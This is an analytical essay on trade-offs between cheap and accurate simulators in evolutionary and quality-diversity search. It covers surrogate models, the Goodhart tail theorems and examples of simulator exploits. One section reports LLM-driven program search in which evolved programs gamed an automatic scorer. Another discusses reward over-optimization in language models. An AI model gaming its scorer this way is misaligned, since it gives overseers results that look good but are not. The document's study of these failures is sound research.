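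ARIA raised the coverage of the corrected archives by at least 50% on all three tasks Grillotti and colleagues tried. On Ant it reached a QD-score of 766, compared with 307 for fixed repetition with the same total budget. The starting archive took 2 million evaluations, less than half a percent of the 430 million in the full run, so ARIA used nearly all the budget to make behaviours repeatable and extend them to new cells. Its performance also depends on the starting archive. On the walker, when it started from an ordinary MAP-Elites archive, it scored 81, less than half the score of fixed repetition.

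These results make premise 3 seem less like a general rule. Extract-ME tries a quarter fewer new candidates than it could, yet it ends with at least as much real variety as any rival method because the archive it builds on contains fewer false finds.

### Breadth from a surrogate

The main objection to premise 3 is that a search can try a huge number of candidates without evaluating most of them in the accurate simulator. Gaier and colleagues' method, Surrogate-Assisted Illumination (SAIL), does this with a Gaussian process, a surrogate model that predicts each design's score from the scores of similar designs. The Gaussian process also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which grows with distance from the designs already evaluated in the simulator.

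In the wing-section experiment, SAIL started with 50 designs spread evenly over the ten parameters, and evaluated them in the simulator. It fitted the surrogate to the results and ran MAP-Elites on the surrogate alone, scoring each design by

predicted score + *κ* × uncertainty,

where *κ* is a number that the user sets. A design could therefore win its cell by looking good or by being unfamiliar. SAIL then chose ten winners from cells spread over the grid, evaluated them in the simulator, refitted the surrogate and started again. After 95 such rounds it had used 1,000 evaluations. It then ran MAP-Elites once more with *κ* set to zero, to produce a map of the designs that the surrogate predicted to be best.

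In *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2018) compared this map with the best designs from 11.5 million CMA-ES evaluations. In nearly half the cells, SAIL's design scored within 5% of the best. MAP-Elites without a surrogate found worse designs even with 100,000 evaluations. Those evaluations took 6.5 hours, while SAIL took about 30 minutes, including nearly a million predictions by the surrogate. Most of the 30 minutes went to the surrogate, because this simulator needs only a fraction of a second per wing section. SAIL would save even more time with a slower simulator.

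SAIL only works if a design's cell can be determined without simulating the design. The height of a wing section can be measured from the drawing, but a robot's footfalls are known only once it walks. BOP-Elites, proposed by Kent and colleagues, fits a separate Gaussian process to each feature as well as to the score, so it can estimate the chance that an untried candidate will land in each cell. It multiplies each chance by the expected improvement in that cell, which is the average amount by which the candidate would beat the cell's current elite, counting a failure to beat it as zero. The candidate's value is the sum of these products over all cells. BOP-Elites simulates the candidate with the highest value, updates its models and repeats.

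Suppose a candidate has a predicted score of 0.7, with no uncertainty, and has an 80% chance of landing in a cell whose elite scores 0.6 and a 20% chance of landing in an empty cell. Its value is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22, and nearly two-thirds of that comes from the empty cell. The rule therefore pushes the search towards new behaviour without a separate reward for novelty. The search can also get stuck at the edge of the reachable cells, because a cell that no design can reach stays empty and the rule keeps favouring candidates that might land in it. BOP-Elites therefore ignores cells that a candidate is too unlikely to reach, becoming stricter as its models improve.

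On the robot arm with 625 cells, BOP-Elites scored 500 with 1,250 evaluations, slightly more than MAP-Elites did with 50,000. MAP-Elites needed about 100,000 evaluations, 80 times as many, to overtake it. On the wing section, BOP-Elites scored 2,207, while MAP-Elites scored 2,059 with 50,000 evaluations.

SAIL did less well in this comparison than in its original test. With 1,250 evaluations it scored 1,833 on the wing section, below MAP-Elites with 50,000 evaluations, although two of SAIL's three inventors took part in the study. One likely reason is that the flow simulator fails on some shapes, which BOP-Elites learned to avoid. It attempted an average of 83 such shapes per run, while SAIL attempted 373. A surrogate can clearly save many evaluations, but how many depends a good deal on the details of the method.

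### Where surrogates stop working

A Gaussian process predicts from nearby evaluated designs, which become scarcer as the number of parameters grows. Trying just two settings of each parameter in every combination takes 1,024 evaluations for ten parameters, but about 69 billion for the 36 parameters of the six-legged robot's gait. Kent and colleagues note that Gaussian processes are generally considered unsuitable beyond about ten dimensions. The neural network that controls Ant in the Extract-QD tests has 312 parameters. For controllers like that, running the simulator many times is still the usual way to find a wide variety of solutions, so premise 3 still mostly applies.

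Ten dimensions isn't a strict limit, since Gaier and colleagues used SAIL to design streamlined shells for recumbent tricycles with 16 parameters and a full three-dimensional flow simulator. They used 1,000 evaluations and sorted the designs by volume and curvature. They estimated that running a conventional optimizer for comparison would take 3,000 hours on 80 processor cores, so they instead described the shells in two different ways and ran SAIL on each. The results agreed to within 5% in more than two-thirds of the cells, but one of the descriptions couldn't produce shells that were both very large and strongly curved, so more evaluations would not have filled those cells.

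The number of evaluations is also limited, because the computation for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of designs in it and becomes impractical beyond a few thousand. This limits how fine the grid can be, since 1,250 evaluations can't put a tested design in each of 2,500 cells. Kent and colleagues got around this by using the models from a run with 625 cells to predict a design for each of the 2,500. When they checked these designs, counting any that landed in the wrong cell as zero, the QD-score was 1,765, just above the 1,742 that MAP-Elites reached with 50,000 evaluations.

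Most of the designs in such a map have never been simulated, so how much of its variety is real depends on how accurate the predictions are. On the wing section, more than 90% of SAIL's predictions of the logarithm of the drag were within 5% of the simulator's value. If the natural logarithm is −5, a 5% error in it can change the drag itself by as much as 28%. The errors clustered among shapes for which the flow simulator often failed to give a valid result, so one part of the map was much less trustworthy than the rest.

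All these successes were on problems where similar designs mostly get similar scores. A legged robot can be different, because a slight change in timing may decide whether it walks or falls. If a behaviour occurs in one design out of 20,000 and nothing near it scores unusually well, the surrogate has no data from which to predict it, so a million predictions are no more likely to reveal it than the thousand evaluations they are based on.

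## How trying more candidates finds more simulator errors

By premise 7, each new candidate gives a search another chance to find a simulator error as well as another chance to find a better design. The harm depends mostly on whether the errors are small and common or large and rare.

### Small errors in every score

Suppose that each candidate has a true value *V* and that the simulator reports *V* + *X*, where *X* is its error. Both vary from candidate to candidate along a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), independently of each other. Let the average candidate have a true value of 0, and let true values have a standard deviation of 1. If the errors have a standard deviation of *s*, the correlation between score and true value is

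*r* = 1/√(1 + *s*<sup>2</sup>).

A perfect simulator has *r* = 1. If the errors vary as much as the true values do, *r* is about 0.71.

Now let the optimizer draw *n* candidates at random and keep the top scorer. On average, the winner's score is *m*(*n*) standard deviations above the mean, where *m*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. With normal variables, a candidate whose score is *z* standard deviations above the mean has an expected true value of *r* × *z*. The winner's expected true value is therefore

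*r* × *m*(*n*).

Suppose an engineer has a budget of 100,000 units, a rough evaluation uses 1 unit, and an accurate evaluation uses 100 units and has no error. The engineer can try 1,000 candidates accurately, for which *m* is about 3.24, or 100,000 roughly, for which *m* is about 4.39. The rough plan gives a better result only if *r* is above 3.24/4.39, or about 0.74. If *r* is 0.5, the best candidate from the rough plan is worth about 2.2, and the engineer would need more than ten billion rough evaluations to match the accurate plan.

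The threshold depends on the budget, even though the cost ratio stays at 100.

| Budget | *m*, accurate plan | *m*, cheap plan | *r* the cheap plan needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.54 | 3.24 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 2.51 | 3.85 | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 3.24 | 4.39 | 0.74 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.85 | 4.86 | 0.79 |

A cheap simulator helps most when the accurate one would allow only a handful of tries. With a large budget, both plans reach the far end of the bell curve, where a hundred times as many candidates adds little. (All of this assumes that the engineer takes the top scorer without checking it. Re-scoring the best few in the accurate simulator changes the result a good deal.)

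Premise 7 holds even with such mild errors. With *r* at 0.74, the highest-scoring design from 1,000 fast evaluations scores 4.38 on average, of which 2.40 is true value and 1.98 is error. With 100,000 evaluations, the average rises to 5.93, with 3.25 from true value and 2.68 from error. The longer search is still worth running because true value increases along with the error.

Drug developers face a similar choice, because they have to select compounds using quick laboratory tests instead of slow trials in patients. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, used the same normal model to calculate what share of the selected compounds would be good. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved that share more than testing ten times as many compounds, and in some cases it could offset a hundredfold difference in the number tested. The formula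 *r* × *m*(*n*) gives similar results. Going from 100,000 candidates to 10 million raises the winner's expected value by about 21%, and improving *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 raises it by 20%.

Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010 while laboratory methods became far faster. They hypothesized that the tests had become worse at predicting what works in patients. In their model, even a small decline in predictive accuracy could have cancelled large gains in speed, but they didn't measure whether such a decline took place.

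### Large errors in a few scores

Many simulator bugs leave nearly every candidate with about the right score but give a few absurd ones, as when the can flew out of the basket at 22 metres per second. The errors therefore don't follow a bell curve.

Suppose that one random candidate in 10,000 is an exploit that outscores every honest candidate. The chance of drawing at least one exploit, calculated with the same formula as for any other rare behaviour, is about 10% with 1,000 candidates and more than 99.99% with 100,000. For the table, also suppose that the simulator is otherwise perfect and that an exploit's true value is no higher than the average candidate's, which is 0 on this scale.

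| Candidates tried | Chance that an exploit wins | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | about 0 |

The expected true value peaks at roughly 900 candidates. An engineer who could run 100,000 low-compute evaluations would do better to stop there, though in practice nobody knows how frequent an undiscovered bug is.

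The correlation *r* does not reveal this problem. If the bug adds 10 standard deviations to the score of one candidate in 10,000, the correlation between score and true value is still about 0.995, far above the 0.74 that the cheap plan needed. An engineer who checked the simulator against reality on 500 random designs would have a 95% chance of seeing no exploit. A simulator can therefore pass an ordinary accuracy test and still be useless for picking the best of 100,000 designs.

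### Light and heavy tails

Many error distributions fall between these two cases. Their most important feature is the tail, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A normal distribution has a light tail. An error of more than four standard deviations is about 43 times rarer than one of more than three, and an error of more than six is about 290 times rarer than one of more than five. In a heavy tail, the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, if the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*<sup>2</sup>, errors larger than 2*x* are only four times rarer than errors larger than *x*.

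Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the goal has the heavier tail and optimization keeps helping. As the discrepancy's tail becomes heavier, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers falls to zero. In the strong form it becomes negative, so the expected true value drops as the search pushes the score higher.

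*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is about language models trained with an imperfect learned reward, but two of its theorems apply to any score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error. The theorems describe the candidates that score above a threshold as that threshold rises without limit. Searching longer has much the same effect as raising the threshold, because the top-scoring candidate has a higher score.

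One theorem covers errors with very light tails, including normal ones. If true values have no upper limit, the expected true value of the candidates above the threshold rises without limit as the threshold rises. The other theorem covers heavy-tailed errors whose tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true values. In that case, the expected true value falls back to that of an average candidate.

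A candidate's score is its real merit plus the simulator's error. If both are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a candidate that scores 20 most likely has about 10 of each, because a single error of 20 is far rarer than that combination. A winner with a huge score therefore has a lot of real merit. If the error instead has the 1/*x*<sup>2</sup> tail, an error of 20 occurs once in 400 candidates, while a merit of 10 is still almost impossible. Nearly every candidate that scores 20 is then an ordinary design with a huge error.

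Physical simulators are at some risk of the bad case, because real performance has limits that simulated performance may not. Motors and friction limit how far a real robot can walk in ten seconds, but a bug in the contact calculation can throw a simulated one almost any distance. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score would prevent the extreme outcome. An engineer can apply this by rejecting any gait faster than the motors allow, although an exploit with a believable speed would still get through.

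Light tails are not enough by themselves, because the theorem also requires the error to be independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true values follow a standard normal distribution and errors average zero at every true value. Designs more than one standard deviation from the average get exact scores, while the mediocre designs in between get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. Only about one design in a billion has a true value of 6 or more, but an average design scores that high about once in 740 tries, because it needs an error of only three standard deviations. Almost all designs with very high scores are therefore mediocre. Kwa and colleagues state that the expected true value approaches 0 as the threshold rises. Direct calculation gives 1, because the best of the mediocre designs need the smallest errors to reach the threshold, but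 in either case further search eventually stops helping.

Simulator errors usually depend on the design. The four-legged robot's simulator was least accurate for gaits with slipping feet or poor balance, so a search that moves towards such gaits will have larger errors than a random sample would.

### Breeding from exploits

So far the candidates have been drawn independently. If the thousandth of 100,000 candidates exploits a simulator error, the remaining 99,000 are still fresh draws, and nearly all of them will not exploit an error. An engineer who notices the exploit can delete it and take the best candidate further down the list that doesn't rely on an error, and loses very little by doing so.

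An evolutionary optimizer uses the exploit as a parent. Most of its slightly altered copies contain the same error and also score well, so they displace valid candidates, and few later evaluations go to improving valid designs. An engineer who deletes the exploits at the end is left with whatever the search had found before they spread. Evolution can also reach errors that are too rare for random sampling to find. If a simulated creature gains a little speed by sinking slightly into the floor, it becomes the parent of others that sink further, and selection enlarges the error over generations.

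Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found this kind of takeover in program search. In these systems, a language model reads a good program and writes an altered version, which an automatic scorer runs and rates. They replayed the logs of 600 runs of 200 rounds each, with 40 runs for each combination of five tasks and three search methods. They compared these with 8,000 programs per task that the language model wrote from the task description alone.

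One task was to schedule 300 transactions for the highest throughput. The best evolved program scored 5.06 times as high as independent sampling, but it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the scorer had accepted the result. When Oved and colleagues re-ran the programs and counted only complete schedules, the ratio fell to 1.02.

Only 3 of the 120 runs on this task (2.5%) ended with an incomplete schedule as the winner, but people who use these systems often run them many times and keep the best result. If every run had the same 2.5% chance, the best of 40 runs would be an exploit about 64% of the time. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score.

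The logs are weaker evidence that evolution is more likely to find an exploit in the first place. The discoveries in the three runs came from 24,000 evolved programs, or one per 8,000. Even if independent sampling found the exploit at the same rate, 8,000 samples would miss it 37% of the time.

Other scorers had gaps too. On Cloudcast, a task to plan low-cost data transfers, the scorer calculated the price from network data supplied by the program, so a program could understate its price. On PRISM, a scheduling task for language-model servers, the best program in 22 of 120 runs failed a check on how many requests it served, and one served only 2%. That check was already in place, so none of these programs counted as winners. The two mathematical tasks, whose scorers verified the output themselves, had no exploits. With a different language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning schedules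 were complete, so how often exploits appear also depends on what generates the candidates.

Preventing these errors would have taken very little computing. Counting the transactions in a schedule is trivial compared with writing the program, and Oved and colleagues suggest storing one such number for every candidate. Premise 1 doesn't apply to such errors, because removing them makes the score more accurate with almost no extra computing.

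The replay also compared evolution with plain sampling. Each evolved program used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) as an independent one, because the model had to read earlier programs each time. With equal token budgets and exploits removed, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, it won by 23–28%. With Gemini, evolution's advantage on the three systems tasks was larger, averaging 30%, so the margin doesn't depend only on the task.

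### Overdesign in robot swarms

Exploits can also build up gradually. Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016), in *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software*, measured how a search's results on real robots changed as the search went on. They used a swarm of 20 e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots, in a walled arena with two black circles on the floor. The robots had to gather on one of the circles, and the score was the share of the swarm on the circle with more robots.

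A neural network with 50 parameters controlled each robot, and an evolutionary method called EvoStick set the parameters in simulation. Every round, it tested 100 networks ten times each, kept the best 20 and filled the other places with altered copies of them. Birattari and colleagues ran the search 30 times, for 256 rounds each. They saved the best network after rounds 4, 16, 64 and 256, then tested each saved network once in simulation and once on the real swarm.

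Between rounds 64 and 256, the average score rose in simulation and fell in reality, and both changes were statistically significant. The search had used 64,000 simulated runs by round 64 and 256,000 by the end, so the last three-quarters of the runs made the real swarm perform worse. Birattari and colleagues call this overdesign, by analogy with overfitting in machine learning, where a model trained for too long on the same examples gets worse at handling new ones.

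This is unusually direct evidence for premise 7, because only the length of the search changed while the simulator, task and method stayed the same. But it covers only one method and one task, and Birattari and colleagues describe it as preliminary. With only four measured points, the best stopping time could be anywhere between rounds 16 and 256. Because the simulated score kept rising, an engineer would have to test on real robots during the search to find out when to stop.

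### More powerful methods and a restricted one

Birattari's laboratory, IRIDIA at the Université libre de Bruxelles, later ran a broader comparison. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) tested nine ways of evolving neural networks on five swarm missions, such as finding food or passing through a gate in the right direction. The nine methods included EvoStick and several more sophisticated optimizers. Each method ran ten times per mission, with 200,000 simulated runs per design. The researchers also added noise to the simulation and varied the starting conditions, the usual precautions against the reality gap.

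The control was a random walk in which the robots turned whenever they met an obstacle. In simulation, all nine methods clearly beat the random walk, but the more sophisticated optimizers had no meaningful advantage over EvoStick. On real robots, the nine methods were only marginally better than the random walk, and the differences between them disappeared.

The random walk performed about equally well in simulation and in reality, so the simulator was reasonably accurate for behavior that no optimizer had adapted to it. It was much less accurate for the evolved networks. Real robots got stuck against walls and each other, while simulated ones slid past. Simulated robots also followed neat circular paths that real robots, with their slightly different motors and sensors, could not maintain. According to a press release from the Université libre de Bruxelles, a simulated robot that has to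 travel between two areas can do very well by driving in a circle that touches both, but on a real robot, a slight difference in the diameter of one wheel changes the circle, and the robot misses the areas.

Hasselmann and colleagues also tested Chocolate, a method the same laboratory had designed to be less flexible. Chocolate assembles a controller from six ready-made behaviours, such as moving towards the light or away from other robots, and six conditions for switching between them, such as reaching a black patch of floor, so it can't set the wheel speeds freely. It used the same simulator and number of runs. Its performance also dropped on real robots, but much less, and it did significantly better there than all nine neural-network methods.

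Here the method that could express fewer behaviours did better, because many of the behaviours it couldn't express worked only in the simulator. By the reasoning in premises 3 and 4, it should have done worse because it would miss valuable solutions. Hasselmann and colleagues attribute the result to the smaller design space. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because Chocolate also used a different optimizer and modules that people had written in advance. The laboratory was also comparing its own method with others, although it gave all of them the same resources. Restrictions can also rule out useful behaviours, as with the maze robot whose fixed turns prevented it from cutting corners.

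### When a wider search still helps

Drug discovery offers evidence from much larger searches. Chemists now use molecular docking, a simulation that estimates how well a molecule would fit into a protein, to rank libraries of billions of molecules. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* reports that the best docking scores improve steadily as a library grows, but that more artifacts, the chemists' name for exploits, also appear at the very top of the ranking. According to *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024), artifacts can come to dominate the top-ranked molecules.

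Even so, larger libraries seem to give better results in the laboratory. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* cites individual campaigns and side-by-side comparisons in which a larger share of the tested molecules worked, and the successful ones were more potent. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* describes one such comparison, between searches of 2.6 billion and 7 million molecules for the same protein. The larger search produced more potent molecules, including some that activated or suppressed the protein at low concentrations, while none from the smaller search measurably did either. However, only 34 molecules from the smaller search were tested, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

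Chemists test many of the top-ranked molecules, contrary to premise 8, so artifacts do less damage here. If a chemist tests 50 molecules and 30 turn out to be artifacts, 20 genuine candidates remain. An engineer who builds only the top-ranked design from a list with the same proportion of artifacts has a 60% chance of building an artifact if they are spread evenly through the list, and a higher chance if they have the highest scores.

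*DrugGym*, a simulation of whole drug-discovery programmes, gives a similar result for milder errors. With a budget of 200 molecules to make and test, a programme succeeded 7% of the time without a scoring model. When it used a noisy model to score 20 molecules for every one it tested, the success rate rose to 73%. The errors in that model were random noise of a set size, so the result is weak evidence about scoring methods with rare, large bugs.

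## Whether the surprises came from cheap simulation

Premise 4 is that some of the variety lost in a smaller search would have been valid and valuable. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, and the obvious source is the collection by Lehman and colleagues, which has 32 stories from more than 50 researchers. A story supports the premise only if its solution still works under accurate physics and the search needed a great many evaluations to find it. A solution that fails under accurate physics is no loss, and a search with a slow, accurate simulator would probably also have found one that turns up in the first few hundred tries.

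### Energy from nothing

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. When he scored them on swimming, some reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. His simulator used Euler's method, which is fairly accurate for slow movements but can add energy to fast ones.

A block bouncing on a frictionless spring shows how the error depends on the speed of bouncing. The block's energy should stay constant, but each Euler step multiplies it by 1 + (*ωh*)<sup>2</sup>, where *h* is the time step and *ω* is 2π times the number of bounces per second. If *ωh* is 0.01, the energy grows by about 1% over 100 steps. If the block bounces ten times as fast, the energy grows by about 170% over the same number of steps. A search that rewards speed will therefore favour twitching, which gains energy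 from the error. A better integration method removes this advantage.

Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved the soft-bodied creatures that drifted along by sinking into the floor. To save computing, their simulator used a short time step for creatures with many cells, which it estimated to be less stable, and a long one for creatures with few. Over the generations, the creatures shrank to a few cells and so got the long step, which let them sink before the simulator detected a collision. The shortcut made this exploit possible because a creature's size determined how accurately the simulator modelled it, and selection favoured the sizes modelled least accurately.

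Robert Feldt's 1997 simulator of an aircraft brake had a simpler fault. He wanted to evolve software that would stop a landing aircraft smoothly by pressing on two drums attached to a cable. Some of the evolved programs produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number overflowed and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score. Feldt had expected a long search, but these programs appeared almost immediately, so the surprise didn't depend on a large number of evaluations. A check for overflow would have taken practically no computing time.

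These behaviours all disappear once somebody repairs the simulator, so they are evidence for premise 7 and not for premise 4.

Many of the other stories have nothing to do with how accurate the simulator was. Lehman and colleagues think the most common source of surprise is probably a score that doesn't measure what the experimenter wanted. When Sims scored creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten seconds, he got tall, rigid ones that simply fell over. Real towers fall over too, so a perfect simulator would have given them the same score. He fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before the scoring began. An evolved lens system met the formal specification and was twice as good as the best earlier designs, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, which a more accurate optical simulation wouldn't have changed.

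### Plausible but untested

The six-legged robot that walks on its elbows looks like a much better case for premise 4. Cully and his colleagues found this gait with MAP-Elites, using a grid with one cell for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground. The elbow gait filled that cell, which they had assumed no gait could do.

The simulator was fast and the search was enormous, as the premise requires. But Lehman and colleagues don't say when in the search the gait appeared, so it could have taken ten thousand evaluations or ten million. The choice of algorithm also mattered. An optimizer that selected only for speed would probably have discarded this gait, however many candidates it tried, because the robot presumably walks faster on its feet.

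They show the gait only on a simulated robot. The physical robot has recovered from damage using other gaits from such an archive, which is good evidence that the simulator models feet reasonably well. It is weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate when the robot turns over and pushes off with parts not designed to touch the floor.

Another team used MAP-Elites to find many ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. They then repeated the experiment with the gripper unable to open or close, expecting the arm to manage only clumsy pushes. Instead, the search found a way for the arm to grip the box. The arm pushed the box towards its base, then swept quickly across the table and hit the box so that the box forced the fingers apart and ended up held between them. Whether this would work on a real arm depends on how stiff the fingers are and how the box slides. Lehman and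 colleagues don't mention a hardware trial or the number of evaluations.

The arm with the dead motor is the only one of these cases with any measure of search effort. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated arm, the OSCAR-6, to a point in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, the search took five times as long. They watched the arm and discovered that the change had disabled its main motor, so it could no longer turn towards distant targets. The arm still reached them by repeatedly turning its elbow slowly away from the target and whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round a little each time.

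If the researchers had stopped the search at the usual time, they would probably have missed this solution, as premises 3 and 4 predict. The solution may not be valid, though, because it relies on the friction model. An arm that swings out and back along the same path gains a net turn only if friction holds the dead joint still during the slow swing and the joint slips during the fast one. Lehman and colleagues report no test on a physical arm. With an accurate simulator, the motor would have worked and the trick would have been unnecessary.

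### When the quick score is also right

Some surprising designs found with quick scoring have worked in the real world. In the 1990s, professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even a table. His system scored designs on simple properties, such as whether the top was flat, whether the table stayed upright under a load and whether it was light enough to carry. Starting from random shapes, it produced several workable tables, including one with a small, heavy base. One of the evolved tables was built and used for nearly two decades. Because a table doesn't move, a simple calculation can accurately predict whether it will stand.

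Babak Hodjat's system evolved rules for a multiplexer, a circuit that forwards one of several input signals. The solutions had so few rules that the team suspected an exploit, but they tested every possible input and every answer was correct. The rules were compact because they relied on the order in which the program evaluated them. This is a valid surprise, but the problem had no physics to approximate, so there was no choice between a crude simulator and an accurate one.

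Adrian Thompson's slow oscillator is a closer example of the trade-off between accurate simulation and broad search. He simulated 100 logic gates, each with a delay of about a nanosecond, and evolved a circuit whose output repeats only every 0.25 milliseconds, about 250,000 times the delay of one gate. Layzell (1998) reports in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* that the circuit combined two fast oscillations of almost the same frequency, and the slow beat between them produced the output. Layzell lists the oscillator among the few evolved circuits that had been built in hardware, but doesn't say whether this simulated design was the one that worked on a chip.

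### Surprises from physical tests

Several of the best-known surprises come from searches that test every candidate physically. If surprises depended on simulations that take little compute, they should be scarce in such searches.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved their spinning, light-seeking robots on physical hardware. They later worked out that a very large share of the possible settings make the robot spin towards the light, while only a tiny share produce the steering they had expected, which requires a delicate balance. In the formula for rare behaviours, *r* was high for the surprising behaviour and low for the expected one. Even a small search will find a behaviour that is common in the design space, whether or not the experimenter imagined it.

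Thompson's most famous circuit, which distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, was harder to find. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes how he evolved it on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal connections software can rewrite. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured 100 logic cells in a corner of the chip. To score it, the equipment loaded the string into the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. Many people thought the task was impossible because the circuit had no clock or external timing components, and each cell responds within a few nanoseconds.

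Thompson ran 250,000 physical tests, with 50 candidates in each of 5,000 rounds. At about five seconds each, the tests took two to three weeks. The simulated search for hexapod gaits took about as long and made 160 times as many evaluations.

The final circuit responded perfectly using only 32 cells. Some of these cells had no path of connections to the output, but the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. A simulator of ideal logic gates leaves out both effects, so it would have scored this circuit wrongly no matter how many candidates it could evaluate.

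The number of tests still mattered. With a tenth of the budget, the search would have ended at round 500. At round 320, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output, and at round 650 it gave a nearly steady output for only one of the two tones. The last visible errors disappeared at about round 4,100, after roughly 205,000 tests. This is a valid surprise that needed a long search, as premise 4 requires, but the search ran every test on the real chip.

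*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a stranger result. Layzell wanted to evolve a circuit that oscillates at 25 kHz using ten transistors and no capacitors. Oscillation almost never arises by chance in such a circuit, so he also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise, to give the search somewhere to start. Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating themselves. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using the tracks on the printed circuit board as an aerial, and those signals happened to be steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement.

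Because the score rewarded amplification, the experiment produced a working radio that failed at the intended task. The experimenters don't report how many evaluations they ran, but each test took less than eight milliseconds: less than one to set up the circuit, five to let the measuring equipment settle and two to measure. At roughly 125 tests per second, 250,000 would take little more than half an hour. The hexapod simulator, by comparison, ran about 33 evaluations a second.

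For circuits, then, the most accurate evaluation can also be the quickest, contrary to premise 1. Layzell explains that modelling even a few of the physical properties of semiconductors takes so much computing that it severely slows evolution. Standard circuit simulators are also designed for transistors connected in conventional ways, so they are least reliable for the unconventional circuits that make evolution interesting. When he simulated the evolved oscillators, they didn't oscillate, even though he included all the stray capacitance he expected the physical circuit to have.

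Bird and Layzell go further and argue that it is practically impossible to simulate the evolution of a new kind of sensor, because the programmer has to decide in advance which parts of the environment can affect the device. One of their own results shows that a simulator can still reproduce an effect of the environment once someone has discovered it. Some circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed to ground through it. When the experimenters added a resistor to a simulation to stand for the oscilloscope, the simulated circuit worked too.

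Physical evaluation has its own reality gap. Swapping the transistors in an evolved oscillator for nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%, and some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. When Thompson moved his best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although another 100 rounds restored perfect performance. Lehman and colleagues describe the circuit as working only at the laboratory's temperature, which slightly overstates the problem, since Thompson found that it worked over the whole 10°C range that occurred during the search. Still, a score that is accurate for one chip in one room can be misleading for another chip. Thompson proposed testing each candidate simultaneously on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that the search would take no longer.

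In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) returned to these experiments with a modern chip. Loading each candidate took about 3.5 seconds, a delay they call by far the greatest obstacle to their work. They also couldn't divide the tests among several chips of the same model, because the same circuit could behave differently on each. The frequency of one hand-made oscillator ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz across four chips.

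They still got an odd solution from a short search. They wanted an oscillator that would produce a set number of pulses per second, and after 100 rounds the best circuit had an upside-down waveform. Its voltage stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals, and the counter registered a pulse each time the voltage came back up. If they used 50 candidates per round, as in their other experiment, the search needed only 5,000 tests. But the circuit was not very reliable, because its frequency wandered up to 100 Hz from the target.

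Robot bodies are much harder to test this way. *Real-World Robot Evolution* describes a project in which researchers evolved the backbones of swimming robot fish. Building each new generation by hand took days to weeks, which severely limited the number of generations and experiments. Premises 1 to 3 apply in full to a case like this.

### What an exploit is worth

The formula that compared the cheap and accurate simulators gave an exploit a value of zero, which ignores its use as a bug report.

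In NERO, a video game with evolving robots, the robots developed a wiggle that let them climb vertical walls. The wiggle exploited a little-known bug in the commercial game engine, and after the developers dealt with it, the robots walked around the walls. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game Q\*bert that triggered an unknown bug and raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. People had played the game for decades, but even its original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug. Feldt's faulty brakes led him to propose using evolution to test software, and later researchers counted his papers among the early work in a field now called search-based software engineering.

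Repairing a simulator can also lead to better designs. After Sims fixed his, he obtained many other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Cheney's team raised the minimum size of a creature, increased the damping where it touched the ground and changed the rule for the time step. Their system also produced creatures that crawled like inchworms, using opposing muscle groups, and others that galloped on long limbs stiffened by a bone-like material.

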